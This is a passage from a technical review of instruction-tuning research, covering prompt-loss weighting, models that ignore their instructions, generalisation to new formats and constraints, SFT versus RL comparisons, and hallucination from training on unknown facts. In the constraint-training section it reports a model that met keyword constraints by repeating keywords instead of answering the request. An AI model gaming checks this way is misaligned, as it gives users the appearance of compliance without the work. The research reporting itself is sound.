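The paper's headline gain of "over 100%" is a rise from a very low win rate of 4.4 to 9.8. On average over the 18 tests, the method seems mostly to reduce the harm done by standard tuning. The base model scored 49.3, and standard tuning lowered that score with all seven training sets. Including the instruction recovered part of the drop with six of them, and with the seventh, LIMA, it raised the score slightly above the base model's.

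Shi and colleagues found some direct evidence that the benefit comes from reduced overfitting. Models trained with the instruction included had a higher loss on the training data but a lower loss on new instruction data, and their answers overlapped less with the training examples.

Chatterjee and colleagues, who gave prompt and response tokens separate weights, also measured how sensitive models are to misspelt, reworded or reformatted versions of the same request, using 5,000 requests from Alpaca's data. The standard loss produced the least sensitive model in only one of 15 combinations of base model and training set. With Llama-3-8B, training with the standard loss increased sensitivity over the base model on all three training sets.

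Lowering the weight on the response had the most consistent effect. Counting the prompt and response equally, as Shi and colleagues do, gave the best average benchmark score in only one of the 15 combinations. The two studies' results also differ on when the prompt should count. Shi and colleagues found the greatest benefit with short answers to long instructions, whereas in Chatterjee and colleagues' results, higher prompt weights went with longer answers relative to the prompts. The latter correlation is very weak evidence because it rests on three training sets. Chatterjee and colleagues found no weights that work best everywhere.

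They also noticed that standard tuning lowers the probability the model assigns to the prompts, even though the loss doesn't include them. They suspect this harms the model's understanding of instructions, which is plausible but untested.

Low sensitivity to wording isn't enough to make a model good at following instructions, because a model that ignores its instructions entirely will give the same answer however the user words them.

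### Graph-reading models

Some graph-reading models ignore their instructions. In *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models adapted to read graphs, such as networks of research papers linked by citations. In these systems, a separate encoder compresses a paper and its links into a few vectors, which take the place of words in the prompt. The instruction is to choose the paper's category from a list.

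The researchers kept the input the same and changed the instruction in four ways, with ten versions of each:

- They reworded it.
- They replaced the category names with broader ones, so that "Machine Learning" became "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".
- They asked for the least probable category instead of the right one. A model passed if it stopped giving the original answer on papers it had classified correctly.
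- They replaced the request with an irrelevant sentence, for example about ducks preparing a concert, followed by the list of categories. A model passed if it didn't name a category.

The scores are percentages. The models had different test sets, so scores should not be compared across rows. GPT-3.5, a general assistant, received the information as ordinary text.

| Model | Original | Reworded | New category names | Least probable | Irrelevant sentence |
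|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.3 | 81.5 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| GOFA | 70.0 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| InstructGLM | 82.4 | 56.4 | invalid | 14.6 | invalid |
| GraphGPT | 54.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 82.4 |
| TEA-GLM | 47.5 | 35.7 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| GraphTranslator | 26.6 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 70.7 | 91.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.8 | 67.8 | 60.3 | 89.6 | 97.5 |

LLaGA classified the paper 97% of the time even when the prompt was about ducks, so it had evidently learned to classify regardless of the instruction. A test that only reworded the prompt would have made it look robust. GraphTranslator's high scores in the last two columns may reflect confusion more than understanding, since any answer other than the original one counts as a pass in the "least probable" test.

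Zhang and colleagues then retrained LLaGA and GraphGPT with ten reworded templates and ten with new category names, without adding any training data. This worked very well for the changes it covered. On the three datasets used for retraining, LLaGA's average with new category names rose from about 16% to 90%. But its score fell from 2.7% to 1.6% on the "least probable" request and from 2.8% to zero on irrelevant sentences, and GraphGPT also got worse on both.

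These results are weak evidence about general assistants. The graph-reading models were trained with one fixed instruction per task, so they could do well in training without using it. GPT-3.5 had been tuned on a wide range of requests and did far better, although its input was also easier for a language model to process. The retraining result is more broadly relevant to instruction tuning because it shows that adding variants of an instruction can teach a model those variants without teaching it to pay attention to instructions in general.

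### New output formats

In *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (October 2026), Chandra, Sharma and colleagues had models listen to a clip and describe how the person speaks, such as their accent, mood or pace. The instructions in the study's own training data ask for ordinary descriptions. To test new output formats, the researchers wrote 36 instructions of other kinds, including strict JSON, YAML (another machine-readable format), numerical rating scales, limits on length or vocabulary, and roles such as a call-centre evaluator.

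Each model answered all 36 instructions for 32 clips, and another language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it followed the instruction. The table shows some of the results. "Labelled fields" means a template with named slots to fill in, and "brief commands" are very short instructions.

| Model | Ordinary description | Labelled fields | Tags and lists | Brief commands | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
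| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 7.26 | 3.34 | 4.12 | 6.39 | 7.47 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.27 | 4.00 | 5.63 | 5.84 | 6.96 |
| Voxtral-Small | 5.43 | 7.68 | 7.30 | 3.46 | 5.82 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.08 | 8.89 | 9.07 | 7.89 | 7.72 |
| MOSS-Audio | 8.00 | 8.57 | 8.34 | 8.39 | 8.33 |
| SALMONN | 6.30 | 7.86 | 7.45 | 6.90 | 7.67 |
| SALMONN, tuned on six kinds of description | 6.69 | 7.85 | 8.28 | 6.67 | 7.68 |

No format is hard for every model. Audio-Flamingo-3 scores less than half as much on labelled fields as on ordinary descriptions, while Voxtral-Small does better on labelled fields but badly on brief commands. A single average would hide these differences.

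The last two rows show what varied training added. The researchers tuned SALMONN on six kinds of description for each clip, such as the speaker's emotion or the impression on a listener. When asked for those same kinds of description, the model followed the instruction in 75.0% of its answers, up from 58.5%. On the 36 new instructions, the simple average of the five columns rose only from 7.2 to 7.4, with most of the gain in tags and lists. The training evidently helped much more with the kinds of request it contained than with new ones.

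Following the format also didn't guarantee accurate content. On the six familiar kinds of description, Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 8.21 out of 10 for following instructions, but a panel of three judge models gave its summaries only 3.88 for agreement with what was known about the recording.

This is better evidence about general instruction following than the graph study, because most of these models had trained on many tasks. The new formats were absent from the study's own training set, but the other models may have seen plenty of JSON. A single judge model also assigned the scores, though a program could have checked whether the JSON was valid. Because these systems join an audio encoder to a language model, a failure could come from the audio training rather than the language model's instruction tuning.

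### New constraints

IFEval, the standard test of checkable constraints, covers only 25 types, and developers often train on the same ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, which tests models on 58 new constraints, such as using twice as many statements as questions or writing every fifth word in French. The researchers added these constraints to 300 unpublished requests from ChatGPT users and checked by hand that each constraint suited its request.

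When IFBench came out, even models with 2 billion parameters could score above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. The IFBench paper also tracks the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 through its training stages.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| SFT, DPO and RL (the released model) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
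| SFT, DPO and RL on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, with a reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The gap between the two benchmarks was already 52 points after SFT, and it was about the same for the released model. Pyatkin and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that models overfit to IFEval's constraints. Overfitting is probably part of the explanation, but they also chose the other benchmark's constraints to be challenging, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as novelty.

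Another of their experiments separates the two better. They trained models with RL on IFEval's constraints but changed the numbers, so a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Such a model consistently did worse than one trained on the test range, which means it had not fully learned "at most N sentences" as a rule that applies to any N. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range, and often better.

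Here too, training on more types of constraint improved results on unfamiliar ones. So did putting up to five or six constraints in one prompt, although the test prompts never had more than three. *VerIF* (2025) also reports some carry-over from RL. Its training data covered five types of constraint, and scores improved on most of IFEval's types, including some outside the training data, though the covered types improved more.

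Training hard on constraints can make a model worse at answering the request itself. One model, asked to work out the best price for a flower shop's plants and to include certain keywords, just kept repeating the keywords. GPT-4.1, judging the answers without seeing the constraints, preferred those the model had given before this training. Adding a reward model restored most of the AlpacaEval score, but IFBench fell back to 30. Much of the IFBench gain may therefore have come from meeting the constraints while answering the request less well.

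Scores have risen a lot since then. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, listed Grok 4.3 first on its *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The gap between IFBench and IFEval scores has also narrowed. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B has 76.5% on LLM Stats' *IFBench* leaderboard and 95.0% on its IFEval leaderboard, updated in June 2026, a difference of 18.5 points.

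Current models are clearly much better at following these constraints, but it is less clear how much of the improvement would carry over to new ones. IFBench's constraints and the code that checks them have been public since 2025, so developers can now train on similar constraints, as they did with IFEval's.

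## Do models learn less general skills from example answers than from rewards?

Tülu 3 followed IFBench's unfamiliar constraints much better after RL on constraints than after SFT alone. Results like this fit a common view among researchers that models memorise example answers but, when trained with rewards, learn skills that carry over to new situations. This view is hard to test because SFT and RL usually differ in their data as well as in their training signal.

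### Copying an answer or scoring an attempt

In one card game, the player must combine the values of four cards to make 24. If the cards are a jack (worth 10), a 4, a 2 and an ace (worth 1), one solution is 10 × 2 + 4 × 1. SFT needs a written solution like this one, and makes the model more likely to produce it. The formula 10 × 2 + 4 ÷ 1 is also correct, but the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so training on the first solution tends to make the second less likely.

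RL needs only a way to score answers. The model writes its own attempts, and training raises

expected reward = sum over all answers of p(answer | question) × reward(answer)

Both formulas earn the full reward here, so RL has no reason to prefer one to the other. Software can't try every possible answer, so a popular method called GRPO compares a small group of attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

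If two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely.

In this example, RL trains the model on eight answers to the question, all of which it wrote itself. SFT typically trains it on one, often written by a person or another model. If the RL model does better on new tasks, the reason could be the reward, the number of answers or their source.

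### InstructGPT's two models

An early comparison comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. They then trained a reward model on labellers' rankings of four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and used 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

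On prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set, labellers preferred the largest RL model's answer to the SFT model's answer 73.4% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

This was a large improvement, but it isn't evidence of more general skill. The test prompts were the same kind as the training prompts, and the reward model had learned to predict the same kind of judgment that the test measured. RL also used tens of thousands of additional prompts and rankings. Ouyang and colleagues observed that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, both rare in its training data, but they compared it with GPT-3, not with the SFT model.

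The choice of examples mattered nearly as much as RL. GPT-3 tuned on about a million examples from FLAN won only 29.8% of comparisons with the same SFT model, although both had learned purely from example answers.

### A card game with changed rules

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on the card game described above. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. For a hand of jack, 4, 2 and 1, the formula 10 × 2 + 4 × 1 is then no longer allowed, and the player has to find something like (11 + 1) × (4 − 2).

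The researchers also used a navigation task in which the model follows written directions through a city. It learned to answer with compass directions, such as "northeast", but the test required relative ones, such as "slightly left".

After some initial SFT, the researchers continued training from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computing power for each. The table shows performance under the changed rules, in percent. The navigation figures are the share of individual steps the model got right.

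| Task under changed rules | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL helped and SFT hurt in all four cases. The same happened when the researchers changed what the model saw but not the rules. For example, after training on only black cards, the RL model's score on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2%, while the SFT model's fell to 13.7%.

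In the card game, however, more of the gap comes from SFT making the model worse than from RL making it better. The RL model still failed 85% of the time under the new rule. Its gain also depended on a program that checked each formula and let the model try again. RL improved performance under the new rule by about six points when the model had up to ten tries, but by only half a point when it had one.

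SFT's score of 1.3% on text navigation is suspiciously low, since choosing randomly among the permitted directions would presumably do better. This suggests that the model was still answering with compass directions, which would mean it failed to follow the prompt rather than failed to navigate.

RL also needed SFT to work. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program couldn't extract a formula to score. But when RL started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, it couldn't restore performance under the new rule, and the model kept applying the old one. Raghavendra, summarising a series of fine-tuning experiments, similarly concludes that a little SFT teaches the style of step-by-step reasoning, after which RL can use its weaker signal to improve accuracy.

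### Playing by the old rules

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) investigated why SFT fails when the rules change. They used the same card game, along with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, they trained models to answer with "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with prompts that renamed the moves, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.

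Like Chu and colleagues, they found that performance under new rules collapsed as SFT went on. They also measured how often an answer at least obeyed the stated rule, for example by using only the digits 1 to 4. Most answers did at first, but the share fell rapidly during training, so the models increasingly failed to follow an instruction they had been able to follow earlier.

Lin, Sang and colleagues suspected that this happened because the instructions never varied. If every training prompt says that a jack is worth 10, a model can reduce its loss by using only the cards and ignoring that sentence. To test this, they built "fake environments", in which the prompt states a new rule but the program scores the answer by the old one. A model should fail this test if it follows the new rule, and do as well as it did in training if it ignores the rule.

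| Model and task | Old rule | New rule | New rule in prompt, old rule in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Sokoban | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Sokoban | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cards | 71% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cards | 61% | 23% | 1% |

In the first three rows, the models still solved the puzzles but played by the old rules. This strongly supports the frozen-prompt explanation for those rows, but not for the fourth, where Qwen sometimes applied the new card values correctly and almost never used the old ones. The graph-reading model LLaGA, which also trained with one fixed instruction per task, had a similar fault.

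The obvious remedy is to vary the rule during training. In Sokoban, the researchers drew four random words for each example and stated in the prompt which word meant which move. In the card game, they used several values for the face cards. They also replaced the bare answers with worked reasoning, both with and without varied rules. The table shows Llama's success rates in percent on rules and puzzles that were not in the training data.

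| Training | Cards: J, Q, K worth 5 | Cards: J, Q, K worth 11, 12, 13 | Cards: five cards | Sokoban: random symbols as moves | Sokoban: larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Answers only, varied rules | 64 | 6 | 0 | 85 | 12 |
| Worked reasoning | 91 | 86 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 93 | 89 | 23 | 99 | 30 |
| RL after brief SFT | 87 | 76 | 37 | 10 | 2 |

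Varying the rules solved most of the problem in Sokoban, and success in the fake environments fell to zero. Retraining LLaGA with ten new templates had worked only for the kinds of change the templates covered. In Sokoban, almost every example had its own set of words, which may be why the skill carried over to symbols the model had never used as moves.

But training on varied rules barely helped with the rule change that Chu and colleagues had tested. With face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, Llama succeeded only 6% of the time. These values are larger than any number in its training problems, so the model had to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as follow the prompt. Adding worked reasoning raised the success rate to 86%. The frozen prompt therefore explains only part of SFT's failure in the original experiment, and the missing reasoning steps probably explain more of it.

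SFT with both changes beat RL in every column except the five-card one. But the comparison overstates SFT's advantage. RL evidently went badly on Sokoban, since Llama reached only 43% even under the familiar rule. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves.

More importantly, the worked reasoning came from a different model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had trained with RL on each task. They had it answer every training problem 16 times and kept the correct answers. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on a skill that carries over to new rules, but not that SFT could have produced the skill without a model that had already learned it through RL.

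### Longer training, better answers and stronger base models

The card game and Sokoban are narrow tasks, and a model trained on them can show few other abilities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues asked whether training on mathematics helps with programming, science and following general instructions. Their main training set has 20,480 mathematics problems, each with long reasoning written by Qwen3-32B that reaches the correct final answer.

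After one pass through the data, the base model Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but little better at programming and science, and it was worse at following instructions. This matches the usual complaint that SFT generalizes poorly. The researchers then trained for eight passes and tested the model along the way.

On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the score began at 37.5%, dropped to 14.8% a quarter of the way through the first pass, and reached 55.1% by the end. IFEval fell from 64.2% to 36.1% and then rose to 68.9%. Meanwhile, the model's programming answers grew from about 800 tokens to 22,000 and then shrank to 12,500. The model seems to copy the length of the examples and explore at random early in training, and to learn only later to use the extra text to check its work. A study that stops after one pass may therefore test the model while its scores are temporarily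 low.

Training for longer isn't always better. Scores eventually fell, even in mathematics, when training used 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased. Eight passes over 2,500 examples worked better than one pass over 20,000 when the number of updates and the batch size were the same.

Ren and colleagues next varied the data. One set had the same mathematics problems with only a step-by-step summary and the answer, without the long reasoning. Another paired the problems with solutions written by people, which were often short and missing steps. A third kept the long reasoning but replaced the problems with Countdown, a number game much like the one with cards. The scores are for Qwen3-14B. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question.

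| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, summaries only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

Training on the human solutions lowered every score, including the one for mathematics. Anyone who had tried only this set would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise. Training on Countdown improved both mathematics and programming, even though Countdown contains only simple arithmetic and no programming. The model can't have learned new facts from it, but presumably learned to try something, notice a mistake and go back, which is useful for many problems.

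The base model mattered too. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the long mathematical reasoning, and the largest improved most broadly. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, got slightly worse at mathematics (58.9% to 56.2%) and programming (9.1% to 7.0%) and never stopped writing very long answers. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, although the researchers described its gains as marginal or negative. Size is also an imperfect guide to capability, since InternLM2.5, an older model with 20 billion parameters, gained less than one point in mathematics from training on Countdown.

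Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on the same questions and for the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including 55.1% against 44.0% on LiveCodeBench and 66.0% against 19.7% on AIME 2024 competition problems. The two methods were about equal on IFEval. The researchers caution that this doesn't make SFT better in general, because the total compute differed and RL is sensitive to how the reward works. The SFT examples also came from a larger model that could already reason well, while the RL model had to find its solutions by itself.

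### Matching the number of answers

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RL using the same number of answers for each. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 general-reasoning benchmarks, covering subjects such as science, planning, health care and everyday physics. RL with GRPO, using eight attempts per problem, raised the model's average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

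For SFT, the researchers collected answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger "teacher" model, and from the model that had just gone through RL. They first used one correct answer per problem, then matched the number of correct and wrong answers that RL had used for each problem. The matched set had about 138,000 answers, of which roughly 98,600 were wrong.

| Source of the SFT answers | One answer per problem | About 138,000 answers |
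|---|---|---|
| Teacher only | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% teacher | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 70% RL-trained model, 30% teacher | 40.1 | – |

With one answer per problem, SFT did worse than RL regardless of where the answers came from. With matched numbers, SFT on the RL-trained model's answers did as well as RL, and the 90/10 mixture did slightly better.

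That 0.6-point lead could easily be chance, because each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and this error doesn't include the variation between training runs. The mixture was also the best of several. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, RL scored 42.5, SFT on the RL-trained model's answers 42.1, and the best mixture 42.6. This time the best mixture was half and half, so the exact proportions look rather arbitrary.

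The SFT loss has no way to mark an answer as wrong, so the model learned to imitate the wrong answers too. These answers helped, possibly because a solution that goes wrong in the last line still contains many good steps. Hou and colleagues had two other models inspect 10,000 of the wrong answers from each source. The models judged the intermediate steps entirely or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with correct ones left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4.

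The researchers attribute the benefit of more answers per problem to rare solution methods. They had a model label the methods in each answer, and it found 138, from factoring to the pigeonhole principle. A few were very common, but most were rare. Training sets with more answers per problem contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used these methods more often on MMLU-Pro. When the researchers removed answers with rare methods from the training set, the number of correct MMLU-Pro answers that used a rare method fell from 108 to 40.

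The paper also includes a mathematical argument based on a simplified model. Each question has K correct methods, and each test question requires a particular one. If a method's share of the SFT data is at least 1/log K, the model learns to use it almost perfectly. If its share is at most 1/K, the model succeeds no more than half the time. With 100 methods, these shares would be about 22% and 1%. With RL, the model learns all the methods equally well, because every correct answer earns the same reward.

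The argument explains how SFT could neglect rare methods, but its conclusion about RL depends on a starting point that favors RL. The simplified model already links each cue in a question to its correct answer, and training changes only the attention weights. These start at zero, so the model has no initial preference among the correct methods. A real language model starts out favoring some methods over others, and RL can only reward a method that the model tries.

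### Scores below chance

Some of the individual scores behind these averages are worse than random guessing. On MMLU-Pro, guessing among the ten options would give about 10%, but the model trained on one teacher answer per problem scored 1.1%, and two mixtures with mostly teacher answers scored 0.7% and 1.2%. The most likely explanation is that the scoring software couldn't find an answer in what the models wrote.

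Some independent evidence supports this. Hou and colleagues report 9.2% on MMLU-Pro for the base model Qwen2.5-7B, while Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for the same model with a different test setup. In the mathematics training, models were asked to put the final answer in a box, and a program looking for another format would miss it. Long answers might also have hit a length limit before reaching a conclusion. Hou and colleagues don't explain the low scores, so this remains an inference.

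A simple check is to recalculate the averages without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, which shows the same pattern. All the SFT models in this table trained on one answer per problem.

| Model | All 12 tests | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, teacher's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |

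RL's lead over SFT on the teacher's answers shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and its lead over the 70/30 mixture almost disappears. So format probably explains much of the apparent weakness of SFT with one answer per problem. It could also explain some of the improvement from 138,000 answers, if the larger sets taught models to finish their answers more readably.

RL's gain is open to the same doubt. Almost nine tenths of it comes from four of the 12 tests (the two versions of MMLU-Pro, a set of planning problems, and BBH, where the base model scored only 10.9%). On tests of everyday physics, school science and health care, RL changed the score by a point or less. Part of what looks like general reasoning may be the ability to give an answer that the scoring software can read, a useful skill that a small amount of SFT usually teaches too.

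### Where the answers came from

These studies are strong evidence that the SFT loss itself does not prevent a model from learning general skills. Models trained with the same loss on enough suitable answers handled new rules and improved in subjects outside the training data. The results of Chu and colleagues still hold for the kind of data they used, which had one fixed prompt.

But Hou and colleagues' best SFT set consisted mostly of answers from a model that had already gone through RL, so SFT still depended on RL. SFT also had an advantage, because it learned from the trained model's answers, while RL had to learn from the model's early, clumsy attempts. For a developer who wants to avoid RL altogether, the more relevant result is that the teacher's answers alone, even with 138,000 of them, raised the average by only 2.9 points over the base model.

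It may be too pessimistic, however. Hou and colleagues trained for one pass at a fairly low learning rate, and in Ren and colleagues' experiments, one pass over a teacher's long reasoning was too little for the benefits to appear outside mathematics. The two studies' results on repetition differ, since Hou and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set of answers worked less well than using a larger set with the same amount of computing. Perhaps a model can learn answers from its own RL-trained version in one pass but needs several for a stronger teacher's reasoning, though no experiment here tests that directly.

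The gap between the two sources fits the evidence from GRAPE, which selects answers to which the student already assigns high probability. The RL-trained model started from the same base model as the student, so its answers should be close to what the student would write, making them nearly on-policy data. The teacher was larger and more capable, but its reasoning was less like the student's. A small share of the teacher's answers may still have helped by adding variety.

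On-policy distillation, which Meta used for Muse Glimmer, combines features of SFT and RL. The student model learns from its own answers, as in RL, but gets feedback on every token, as in SFT, instead of a single reward. Hou and colleagues describe it as an alternative to RL that needs less compute and also reduces forgetting, but they didn't test it.

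## Can example answers teach a model to make things up?

Example answers, especially those written by a person or a larger model, often contain facts that the model being trained doesn't know. In a 2023 talk summarised by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that imitating such answers teaches a model to hallucinate, or present plausible falsehoods as fact.

One of his examples is the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?", whose correct answer is "Solo". What a model learns from this pair depends on whether the film appeared in its pre-training data.

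| | Training answer: "Solo" | Training answer: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the film | To say what it knows | To hold back what it knows |
| The model doesn't know the film | To name a film anyway | To admit that it doesn't know |

Training uses the same loss in all four cases. A model that doesn't know the film can't work out "Solo", but it can lower its loss on many such pairs by producing something that sounds like a film title. It may then do the same when a user asks about another film it doesn't know.

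Checking the example answers for accuracy doesn't prevent this, because "Solo" is correct. The writer would need to know what the model knows. Schulman predicted that small models trained on a larger model's answers, as Alpaca was, would hallucinate more for this reason.

Leo Gao raised the idea before the talk, in his 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, where he pointed out that a human demonstrator may know more than the model that imitates them. Goldberg (2023) also raises it in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* when discussing why demonstrations may not be enough. Schulman thought that examples could teach a model to express doubt, but that teaching it when to do so would take RL.

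### Training on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using short factual questions. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, collecting one greedy answer and 16 random samples per set. They used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

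| Category | Greedy answers | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of facts that were new to the model. The test questions were about other facts, so a falling score meant that the model had become worse at using what it had learned in pre-training.

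The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the training facts were unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, at which point the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had memorised every training answer, and test accuracy had dropped to 38.8%. Across all the training sets, accuracy roughly followed

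accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. If the model learns unknown facts amounting to a tenth of the set, accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. The pattern also held, with smaller effects, for kinds of question that were not in the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are can thus make a model worse at naming a company's founder.

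Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent at the best checkpoint and after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All questions, best | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
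| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After memorising only unknown facts, the model failed on 44% of the questions that its base version had always got right. Training on "maybe known" facts worked better than training on the most familiar ones, apparently because it taught the model to retrieve facts it had recalled less reliably.

Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on separate questions peaks, avoided most of the harm without lowering accuracy. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point, but it prevented most of the decline when training ran longer. Early stopping is harder with a broad instruction set, because accuracy may peak at different times for different tasks.

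The study covers one model and one type of question, and few developers train for close to 50 passes. Its finding is still a caveat to the Facts100 result, which showed that SFT can teach a model usable new facts.

### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what determines the content of a model's wrong answers. They hypothesized that a model can't easily learn each unfamiliar answer separately, so it learns a single "blind guess" for all of them. This guess is the distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples when the same distribution is used for every question.

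They tested this by training Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's predictions came to half B and half C. When the training answers to unfamiliar questions were instead spread evenly over all four letters, the model's guesses on unfamiliar test questions were spread evenly too.

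The researchers then trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained only on true answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often on less familiar test questions. The third was trained to answer "I don't know" just as often but to random questions, and it gave that answer equally often whether or not a test question was familiar.

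This partly contradicts Schulman. If someone first finds out which questions a model can't answer, example answers can teach it when to express doubt, at least on short questions like those in training.

RL doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the same pattern appeared there. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options earned an average of

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

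When abstaining also earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, it abstained.

### Guessing or forgetting?

A learned habit of guessing explains invented answers to unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't obviously explain why Gekhman and colleagues' model lost facts it had known. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that this loss is forgetting. They first reproduced the effect on newer models. As Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 8,000 unknown facts alongside 8,000 known ones, its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. When it trained on known facts alone, its accuracy stayed stable.

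They then taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by no more than 4. This suggests that the training did more than teach the model to answer without knowing, since that alone should make both kinds equally harmful. With 10,000 places, names that were part realistic and part code caused intermediate losses.

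This suggests that learning a new fact mainly disturbs stored facts about similar things. It doesn't entirely rule out learned guessing, since a model might learn to guess only about names that resemble the ones in training. Both could well happen together, with the model forgetting some correct answers and guessing instead.

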